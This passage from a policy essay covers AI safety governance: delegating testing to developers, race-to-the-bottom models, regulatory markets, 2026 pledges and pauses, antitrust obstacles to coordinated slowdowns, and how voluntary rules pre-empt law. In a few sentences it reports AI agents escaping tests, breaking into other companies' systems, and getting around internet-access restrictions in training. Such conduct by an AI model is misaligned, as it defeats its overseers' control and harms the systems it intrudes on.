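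The day's events in Washington fit this reading. According to Basu, Trump vowed on the morning of the signing not to "stifle" AI, and he later praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". None of the three is reported as saying that firms had to do the work because international talks had failed. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but an administration that openly opposes global governance would not have been embarrassed to give this one.

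Dislike of regulation is at most a partial explanation, because the administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and the accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for tougher rules. The White House may instead dislike rules that would bind its own choices. A treaty or a detailed statute would do that, while a voluntary accord or an occasional order would not. This preference could also produce both stalled talks and reliance on firms.

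Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, gives a broader explanation based on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other. Governments often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, because the companies add to national power. Reis cites American and Chinese policies that put AI innovation ahead of governance. This could explain why neither country wants strict international rules. It explains less about delegation, since China controls its firms much more closely than the United States does.

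The stalled talks could still have had some effect of their own, probably mainly on governments that had put off their own laws because they expected an agreement. A treaty would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of a domestic law, so without one a government may prefer a voluntary scheme. But that disadvantage existed before the summits began, so a stall leaves other governments in the same position as before the talks.

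### What would identify an effect

The best evidence would come from governments that wanted an agreement and did nothing to cause the stall. The Paris summit may provide some, because the American position changed with the administration, for reasons that had little to do with AI policy in Canada, Japan or Singapore. A researcher could compare governments that had been waiting for the shared thresholds with similar ones that already had national laws under way, and see which gave more work to private bodies afterwards.

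As an invented example, suppose private bodies' share of testing work rose from 30 percent before the summit to 50 percent a year later in the waiting group, and from 20 to 35 percent in the other group. The share rose by 20 percentage points in the waiting group, but the 15-point rise in the other group suggests that most of that increase would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the stall is the remaining 5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the stall.

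That assumption is hard to defend with so few countries. Governments that wait for a treaty may have smaller ministries or less bargaining power, and either could lead them to rely on firms whether or not talks stall. The comparison should also end before the summer of 2026, to keep responses to the agent incidents separate from responses to the summit. Each policy needs to be dated carefully too. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, two months before the Paris summit, so that law could not be a response to the summit's outcome.

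One could also compare tasks within a single government. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities were on the agenda between the Seoul and Paris summits, while many other AI problems, such as consumer fraud, were not. If the stall mattered, the United States should have turned to firms mainly on the tasks the talks had covered. If it turned to them equally on everything, a general dislike of regulation would be the better explanation.

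A revival of the talks would test the relationship in the other direction. If Washington and Beijing agreed on common tests and the United States then relied less on auditors chosen by developers, treaties and private auditing would look like substitutes. If the United States used the accord's auditors to carry out the agreement, they would look like complements, as Kyoto and the private carbon standards seem to have been.

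Internal documents might settle the American case sooner than any of these comparisons if they showed that officials had prepared a negotiating position or a testing law, then dropped it in favour of the accord because the talks had failed. Such a sequence is documented for Austria's timber label. The government passed a law, trading partners objected, and it retreated and then funded private certification. Nothing similar has become public about the accord.

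## How competition among firms changes the choice

A government that leaves testing to developers is relying on companies that are trying to beat each other to market. Competition discourages careful testing, because a developer that spends an extra month on it may lose customers to one that didn't. But it also means the government can turn to another company when one tests badly.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term. Much of the argument about competition therefore relies on modeling.

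### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A high *µ* means that capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

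The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the expected loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team wins less often and so expects to lose less from the extra risk, while the gain from lowering safety stays the same.

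The next table applies the model's formulas to *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger here. A team that knows it is weak compensates by skimping on safety. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second, so a narrow lead is dangerous. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3.

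Both results have exceptions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams.

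Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge or build trust. A government could encourage both, but mergers would leave it with fewer companies to choose from, and competition authorities might object.

### Racing when firms can respond

Each team in that model chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

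The firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves, even without government involvement, if it is high enough. At levels of danger in between, both outcomes are stable, so a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and may show restraint if it expects restraint.

Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at 60 percent of full speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by 6 percent, so racing adds 4 percentage points. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster, the firms are better off slowing down together only when that risk exceeds 4 percent a year. Even above that level, one firm might gain by returning to full speed alone.

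Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms therefore need to know whether a rival is still holding back. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns teams learning who is ahead before they choose how much risk to take. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without disclosing how capable its models are, and so reveal little about who is ahead.

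In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices. The experimental game left out boards, investors and regulators, so the result is better evidence of the direction of competitive pressure than of its size in a real company.

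*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the resulting danger, but it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the market.

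With three competing labs, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. That rule is close to a halt, since labs put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into making models more capable. If the rule can delay development by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

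Extra competitors can make each lab less willing to wait. With two labs, each accepts another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger, by about 0.05. The required reduction rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. Under the common rule, it is only 0.0025. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

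### Rivalry in the worked example

In the earlier comparison of the three routes, delegation was worth 30 and acting alone 25. If competition at home leads developers to skip more tests, so that the share of promised testing they deliver, *q*, falls from 0.5 to 0.3, delegation is worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.3 − 10 = 14. That is less than the 25 from acting alone, so the government does better to pass a law.

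Competition from abroad can reverse this. If foreign rivals can take more business from developers that follow strict rules at home, the competitive loss from acting alone, *c*, might rise from 25 to 45. Acting alone is then worth 50 − 45 = 5, and delegation is again the better choice despite its poor quality. But foreign competition may also lower *q*, because it gives developers the same reason to cut corners as domestic competition does.

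| Situation | Delegation | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 30 | 25 |
| Domestic rivalry lowers *q* to 0.3 | 14 | 25 |
| Foreign rivalry also raises *c* to 45 | 14 | 5 |
| Foreign rivalry also lowers *q* to 0.15 | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, both routes are worth less than the stalled treaty, which was worth 9 at a 0.2 chance of success. Strong foreign rivalry can therefore make negotiation the best of three bad choices even when it is unlikely to succeed. But rivalry probably also lowers the chance of success, and at 0.1 the treaty is worth only 2.

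Competition can also raise *q*. In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer showed how a regulator that can't judge a company's costs directly can learn about them from similar companies. A government might be able to compare test results in the same way. If five developers report that their newest models can help with a cyberattack and a sixth reports no danger from a similar model, the government knows to check the sixth developer first. The government can also threaten to give the work to someone else. If that threat raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.45, delegation would be worth 26, slightly more than a law would be worth at the original competitive loss.

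Comparing developers works only if they run similar tests, and it fails if they all skip the same one. A government's threat to replace an evaluator is also more believable than a threat to replace a developer, because the government can't easily ask one company to test a competitor's secret model.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He took near-weekly releases as a sign of a healthy market and worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. In the race models, the same releases are a sign of pressure to test less. Both readings could be right, because customers gain from better products while outsiders bear some of the risk.

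### When a rule misses part of the industry

Delegation in the example covered 80 percent of frontier development. If a developer responsible for 20 percent of the total leaves the arrangement, coverage falls to 60 percent and delegation is worth 20, so a law becomes the better choice even with *q* at 0.5. The remaining developers also have more reason to leave, since they now compete with a company that doesn't share their costs.

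When a firm refuses to join a voluntary arrangement, its obligations depend on whether a law backs that arrangement. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice but still had to comply with the AI Act. The White House accord would impose no comparable duty on a company that stayed out of it.

If only one company holds back, the risk falls, but much less than under a common rule. When one of Gan's three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring.

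A limit on each company can also leave a large total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that ran a 1 percent risk every month for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If three companies did this independently, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 30 percent, and with six companies it would be just over half. An industry-wide cap would limit the total risk, but somebody would have to divide it among competitors.

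Rules can also cover only some of the firms that turn a general-purpose model into a product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose AI developer that shares revenue with a specialist, which adapts the developer's technology for uses such as medical screening. They find that a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no requirement.

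As an invented example of the model, suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1. The general-purpose developer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.8. The general-purpose developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which must reach 0.8 by itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market. The requirement therefore lowers safety from 1 to 0.8.

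If the regulator also requires the general-purpose developer to add at least 0.6, the specialist adds 0.5 and the product reaches 1.1. The two firms' combined profit rises from 1.5 to 1.59, so a different split of the revenue could leave both better off. Each firm already wanted the other to invest more, and the rule makes that happen.

This model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show what happens when a rule covers some rival laboratories and not others. It gives a reason to be wary of proposals to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models, since a developer could support such a proposal because it would move the cost of safety to its customers.

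### Letting private regulators compete

Governments could also make private regulators compete. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one, whereas Ball's plan is voluntary and offers participating developers protection from lawsuits. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or more effective ways to reach the government's targets.

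In a regulatory market, developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Suppose a strict regulator's tests cost a developer 5, a lenient one's cost 1, and both give the same right to sell. The lenient regulator saves the developer 4, but if the government shuts that regulator down, the developer loses its certification, which costs it 10. The developer therefore chooses the strict regulator only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 40 percent. Few governments close regulators that often, so developers would need to face a larger penalty or have some other reason to choose strict tests.

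How the government pays private regulators also affects how much they invest in good tests. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when others copy the successful ones. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch gives them little reason to keep improving their tests. Developers learn to behave when a regulator invests in good tests, so the regulator catches fewer of them and earns less from its investment.

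Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A regulator can then earn money even when the industry is safe. The government still needs a way to discover what regulators missed, such as repeating a sample of their tests. If most developers were already careful, a lazy regulator could collect its fee for years before anyone noticed.

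Forest certification is an example of competition between private schemes. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gained a rival in 1999, when European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). Many of them had small family forests and found the FSC's rules expensive or unsuitable. PEFC endorses national schemes instead of applying one international standard, and it now covers a larger area than the FSC. Campaign groups have long criticised it as too close to the industry.

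Competition between the FSC and PEFC forest certification schemes increased coverage but gave forest owners an easier option. It did not simply drive standards down, because buyers and campaigners compared the schemes. In 2004, British officials who reviewed timber schemes for government purchasing accepted PEFC's label as evidence that wood was legal but not that it was sustainable. PEFC changed its rules, and Britain accepted its label as evidence of sustainability the next year. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparisons with the FSC also pushed the American industry's scheme to tighten its standards.

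The British government got this result without writing a forestry standard, because it was a large customer with the expertise to tell the schemes apart. A government that buys AI could do the same with private evaluators, though tests for rare disasters are harder to check than the condition of a forest.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

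This resembles the leading firm's behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up while the firm behind keeps racing. Anthropic removed its promise when it seemed too burdensome, which shows why a self-imposed promise is weak evidence of future restraint. The company could answer that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Gan's results only partly support that answer, because a lone pause still lowers risk in the model.

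Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the whole industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives two reasons for the timing: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators continuing access to their systems and staff, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. For example, they could require extra safety checks once a model reached a certain capability, or limit how much computing power they used for training and how much they used AI to improve AI. The last step would be an international agreement that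 included non-democratic governments and allowed inspections.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too. Judging by ETV Bharat's report of his remarks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, and he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

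More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. This was a more modest request than a slowdown, but a sensible one, because developers can't trust an agreement they can't check.

Companies give up little by making these endorsements. The evaluators could matter more, because they would make it harder to hide a new capability or a broken promise. But they would not limit how fast labs develop AI. Nor does the White House accord that several of the same companies signed later in September, and Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, labs in the model would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the computing power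 from customer services. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that stopped some of its work. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced another pause for its most capable models.

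The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer ever dares to stop. But OpenAI paused after failures that had already brought it legal and political trouble, so it had more reason than usual to stop. The race models mostly concern whether a developer will slow down before anything has gone wrong and without reassurance from its rivals.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

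A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still sincerely want a law that slows its rivals too. Suppose two developers each earn 8 if both test thoroughly, because customers trust the industry, and 6 if neither does. If only one tests, it earns 3 and its rival earns 10. Each earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a rule that made them both test.

But a developer may also want a rule because it hurts competitors. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, and 20 percent if it earns $100 million. A law can avoid much of this disadvantage for smaller companies by exempting them, as the Illinois audit requirement does, or by making the cost depend on the size of the model.

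The distinction became a public dispute after Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, which The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* says would cover certain safety conversations between competitors. Three days after the essay, Ferguson said that companies were seeking "barriers to entry" to protect their position, and that everyone should be deeply suspicious when they also asked for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

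Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the outcome.

The companies gave different answers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Part of the disagreement may arise because Lehane was describing safety discussions, while the exemption would cover an agreement to slow down.

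Ferguson's suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but the leaders' motive matters less than the rule itself. A common speed limit would let the leaders keep their lead, but they would also lose sales of new models. If the limit applied only at the frontier, a smaller company could keep growing until it reached the frontier. A licensing system with high fixed costs, run by people the leaders had chosen, would deserve this suspicion much more.

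### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those that competitors make only to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. According to Holland & Knight, a joint promise to slow development could count as a limit on output, and a good safety argument would probably not save it if a court treated it as automatically illegal. An agreement to fund safety research jointly would look quite different if each company still set its own timetable.

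Companies that cooperate have only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, which helps companies that want to develop safety standards together. The Act doesn't clearly cover an agreement to delay a product.

Competition authorities have good reason to distrust joint delays. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to hold back a technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this, which meant more pollution. The EU's founding treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", so European law could also be an obstacle to a slowdown.

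Current and former American officials mostly think safety work needs no exemption from antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, invited frontier developers to discuss specific concerns with the department. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of its Antitrust Division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Mondaq cites a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, developers could tell each other about a new way to bypass their safeguards or an agent that had escaped a test.

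That guidance does not settle whether firms could agree on when to release a model, how much to spend on training or how fast to proceed. An agency also cannot create an antitrust exemption that Congress has not passed. Government guidance might persuade a court, but private plaintiffs could still sue, as some already have. The need for an exemption was still open to debate in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

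Antitrust law makes it much riskier for AI developers to agree on a common limit on the speed of development than to regulate themselves in other ways, such as pausing alone, admitting evaluators or sharing warnings. A common limit is safer for them if a government imposes it, because each company is then obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. A president who prefers voluntary arrangements may therefore find that developers can't safely agree to slow down together.

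### Chinese and open-weight developers

Amodei's second step covers only democratic countries, so Chinese developers could keep going while American ones slowed. Suppose the Americans are eight months ahead and halve their speed while their Chinese rivals keep their pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. Amodei hoped pacing would gain a year or two for safety research, so a slowdown on that scale could use up the whole lead.

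Chip controls could extend the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, so a national law and an agreement among American companies would complement each other. But if the American government used the lead to slow down safely, it would have to accept that Chinese developers were catching up, which conflicts with its aim of winning the race. Chinese developers would have little reason to slow down while behind. They are more likely to do so if they believe the danger affects them too and the Americans can show that they are holding back.

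Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complicate delegation in another way. The company behind a closed model can watch how people use it, repair its safeguards or switch it off. A company that has released the weights can't recall the copies, so a promise to monitor the model afterwards is worth little, and evaluators would have to do their most important work before release. If a foreign developer releases the weights without testing the model, a domestic law can punish companies that offer it as a service but do little about a person running it on private hardware.

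Yet openness might also reduce the pressure to race. In an ideal case that Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead by moving faster and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because developers usually publish a model some time after building it, and often keep the data and parts of the training method private. Competitors and criminals everywhere get the current model, while its developer keeps a head start on the next one.

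## Whether voluntary rules delay law or prepare for it

Rivalry gives developers reasons to abandon voluntary rules, and a government that relied on them may then want a law. By then, many of the people who once demanded a law may have lost interest. Political scientists call it pre-emption when voluntary rules weaken demand for law in this way. American lawyers use the same word for a federal law displacing state laws, though "federal override" is a clearer name for that. But voluntary rules can also make a law easier to pass, because they show that a duty is workable and give auditors practice.

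A voluntary promise by European carmakers both delayed a law and helped prepare for it. In 1998, their association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995, and the European Commission held off legislating. By 2006, the average was still about 160. The Commission announced a law the next year, and the EU adopted binding limits in 2009. The promise may have delayed regulation by up to ten years, but it also gave the EU a target to adapt and several years of monitoring data. By 2015, the average had fallen to about 120 grams. Some of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, since the gap between official results and emissions on the road grew from under 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent.

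### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how firms can prevent a law by restraining themselves. In their model, firms first choose how much to do voluntarily. People who want regulation then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. They compare this decision to a company's choice of whether to enter a market. An established company usually keeps a rival out by making entry less profitable. Here, firms spend more than they otherwise would on something their opponents want, so that those opponents have less to gain from lobbying.

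Suppose campaigners want developers to run a full set of safety tests, which would be worth 100 to the public and cost the industry 50. Lobbying would cost the campaigners 20 and win a law requiring 80 percent of the tests. Opposing them would cost the industry 5. If developers do nothing voluntarily, the campaigners gain 80 − 20 = 60 by lobbying, and the industry pays 40 + 5 = 45. But if developers already run 60 percent of the tests, the law would add a benefit of only 20, which is what lobbying costs. The campaigners therefore have no reason to lobby, and the industry pays 30 instead of 45.

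| Cost of lobbying | Voluntary testing that prevents a law | Cost to the industry | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 35 | 70 |
| 20 | 60% | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | 30 |
| 80 | None | 0 | 0 |

Developers have to do less when campaigners find it harder to organise. The summer of 2026 probably made organising easier, because campaigners no longer had to explain why an AI agent might break into another company's systems. Under the model, developers would be expected to make new promises at about that time, and the White House accord came in September.

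Maxwell and his co-authors describe conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, counting the money saved on lobbying. If lobbying costs 20, the campaigners get 60 either way and the industry saves 15. But anyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign is worse off, because developers run only 60 percent of the tests instead of 80. In frontier AI, this group includes nearly everyone outside the United States.

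A test of the theory used data on toxic chemical releases and treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation had become more likely. Firms cut their releases as membership grew, which fits the theory but isn't conclusive, because customers and employees in places where more people join conservation groups may also put pressure on firms directly.

Each firm also has a reason to leave the testing to the others. Suppose the industry consists of five equal developers. If one refuses to test, the other four must each run 75 percent of the tests to keep the industry average at 60 percent. This costs each of them 7.5, which is less than the 9 each would pay under a law (8 for the tests and 1 for its share of the lobbying). If two refuse, the other three must each run all the tests at a cost of 10, so they would prefer the law.

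### When the threat of a law fades

A polluter that has installed a filter will probably keep using it, but an AI developer can cancel a promise much more easily, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. In the example, if the campaign for a law has disbanded and would cost 50 to restart, developers can cut their testing from 60 to 30 percent without provoking a new campaign.

Political scientists who study self-regulation emphasise the "shadow of hierarchy", the threat that a government will legislate if firms don't regulate themselves. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied environmental agreements in two European industries and found that this threat made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the firms had pre-empted the legislation, however, they faced much weaker pressure to carry out their promises. The two industries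 then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to their different market incentives.

If the same is true of AI, developers are likely to keep the promises that also make commercial sense. For example, a developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model. It has much less reason to delay a profitable release, so a promise to do so depends more on the threat of a law.

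If a law is unlikely, developers will keep only voluntary promises that cost them little. Suppose keeping a promise costs developers 30 and prevents a law that would cost them 45. If they break the promise, the law might follow. They will keep it only if the chance of the law following is more than two-thirds. If the promise costs only 9, the chance has to be more than 20 percent. A government that wants more from a voluntary arrangement therefore has to be more willing to replace it with a law.

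Governments also have a reason to keep putting off the law. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a regulator, a firm and activists who can boycott the firm. Self-regulation saves the regulator administrative costs, but the chance that it will happen gives the regulator a reason to wait. For example, if a rule would cost 20 to write and enforce, and there is a 30 percent chance that firms will restrain themselves in the next three months, waiting saves 6 on average. The regulator therefore waits if the harm in those months is less than 6. If firms still do nothing, it faces the same choice again and may keep delaying.

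In Egorov and Harstad's model, activists boycott a firm to make it regulate itself when there is no regulator, and to make public regulation more likely when there is one. A boycott would be harder to organise against an AI developer that sells mostly to other businesses, because the public often doesn't know whose AI it is using.

Threatening firms with a law can also backfire. Meyer, in a discussion paper for the London School of Economics, studied self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves goods in containers that pass between ships, trains and lorries. The industry considered the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and the Commission and other EU institutions had fairly high control over the private process, but the threat was still counterproductive. This could happen in any industry where some firms expect to prefer the law to the voluntary rule,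 because the threat gives them a reason to hold out for the law.

American accounting shows that a government can replace private oversight with its own even after decades. In 1977, when members of Congress were considering regulation, the accounting profession set up a system in which large audit firms reviewed each other's work under a private oversight board. The system lasted until the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. A month later, Deloitte gave a clean review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In July 2002, Congress created a public body to inspect audit firms. It had always had the power to do this, but it acted only after a major scandal, 25 years after the private system began.

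### Testing pre-emption on voters, activists and officials

Pre-emption is hard to measure by observing real industries, because firms are most likely to make promises when a law already seems likely. Demand for regulation may therefore be high where firms have made promises, even if the promises reduce it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, avoided this problem by running experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

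In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler gave participants information about voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies limit their own behaviour without a legal duty to do so. The study of voters covered six possible regulations, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The experiments also varied how many of an industry's companies had joined the programme.

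Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The result is most surprising for activists, who presumably know the issues well and have heard corporate promises before. Their response also matters politically because they do much of the organising that leads to laws.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues made the stronger claim that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined. Programmes that only some companies join may therefore have some effect, but the evidence is less firm. As in the example with five developers, a company that stays out leaves part of the problem unsolved. Its absence also gives campaigners a simple argument for a law, which would bind that company too.

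In two studies covering practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019) tested whether people want a law less after companies act, because the problem seems to be under control, or want it more, because they take the companies' action as a sign that the problem needs regulation. They found that announcements of new corporate practices could increase support for legislation, although the effect differed with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could mention corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill.

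The two sets of results can be reconciled because they concern different laws. Malhotra and his co-authors asked whether a modest programme reduces demand for a much stricter law, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already begun to do. If egg producers announce that they are giving up cages, a voter may conclude both that a ban on cages is practical and that stricter limits on farming are unnecessary. Neither study tested this combined explanation, but if it is right, a voluntary rule makes its own adoption as law more likely and a stricter law less likely.

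### From plastic packaging to AI

The six signatories of the White House accord include most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which also build large models, or any Chinese company. A specialist would notice these absences, but an ordinary voter could easily mistake the signatories for the whole industry, especially because the president signed too. If the environmental results carry over, the accord should be fairly effective at reducing demand for stricter rules among people who make that mistake.

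But AI differs from packaging in ways that could change the result. Voters can't see an audit of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon the way shoppers can see whether a supermarket still uses plastic. That might lead them either to trust the companies or to distrust them. New events could also undo any reassurance. People in an experiment usually answer soon after reading about a programme, but a real voter might hear about the accord in September and about another escaped agent in October.

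The results for officials may be the least applicable to federal AI legislation. They come from research that served as a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of American local government officials. Federal legislation depends on members of Congress, who have to consider party leaders and well-funded lobbyists.

A survey experiment on AI could randomly assign people to read nothing about the accord, to read about its six signatories, or to read about a version that every developer had joined. It would then need to ask whether they support a law making the accord's audits compulsory and a law letting the government block a dangerous model. If reading about the accord raised support for compulsory audits but lowered support for the power to block models, both earlier findings would apply to AI.

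### State laws and federal override

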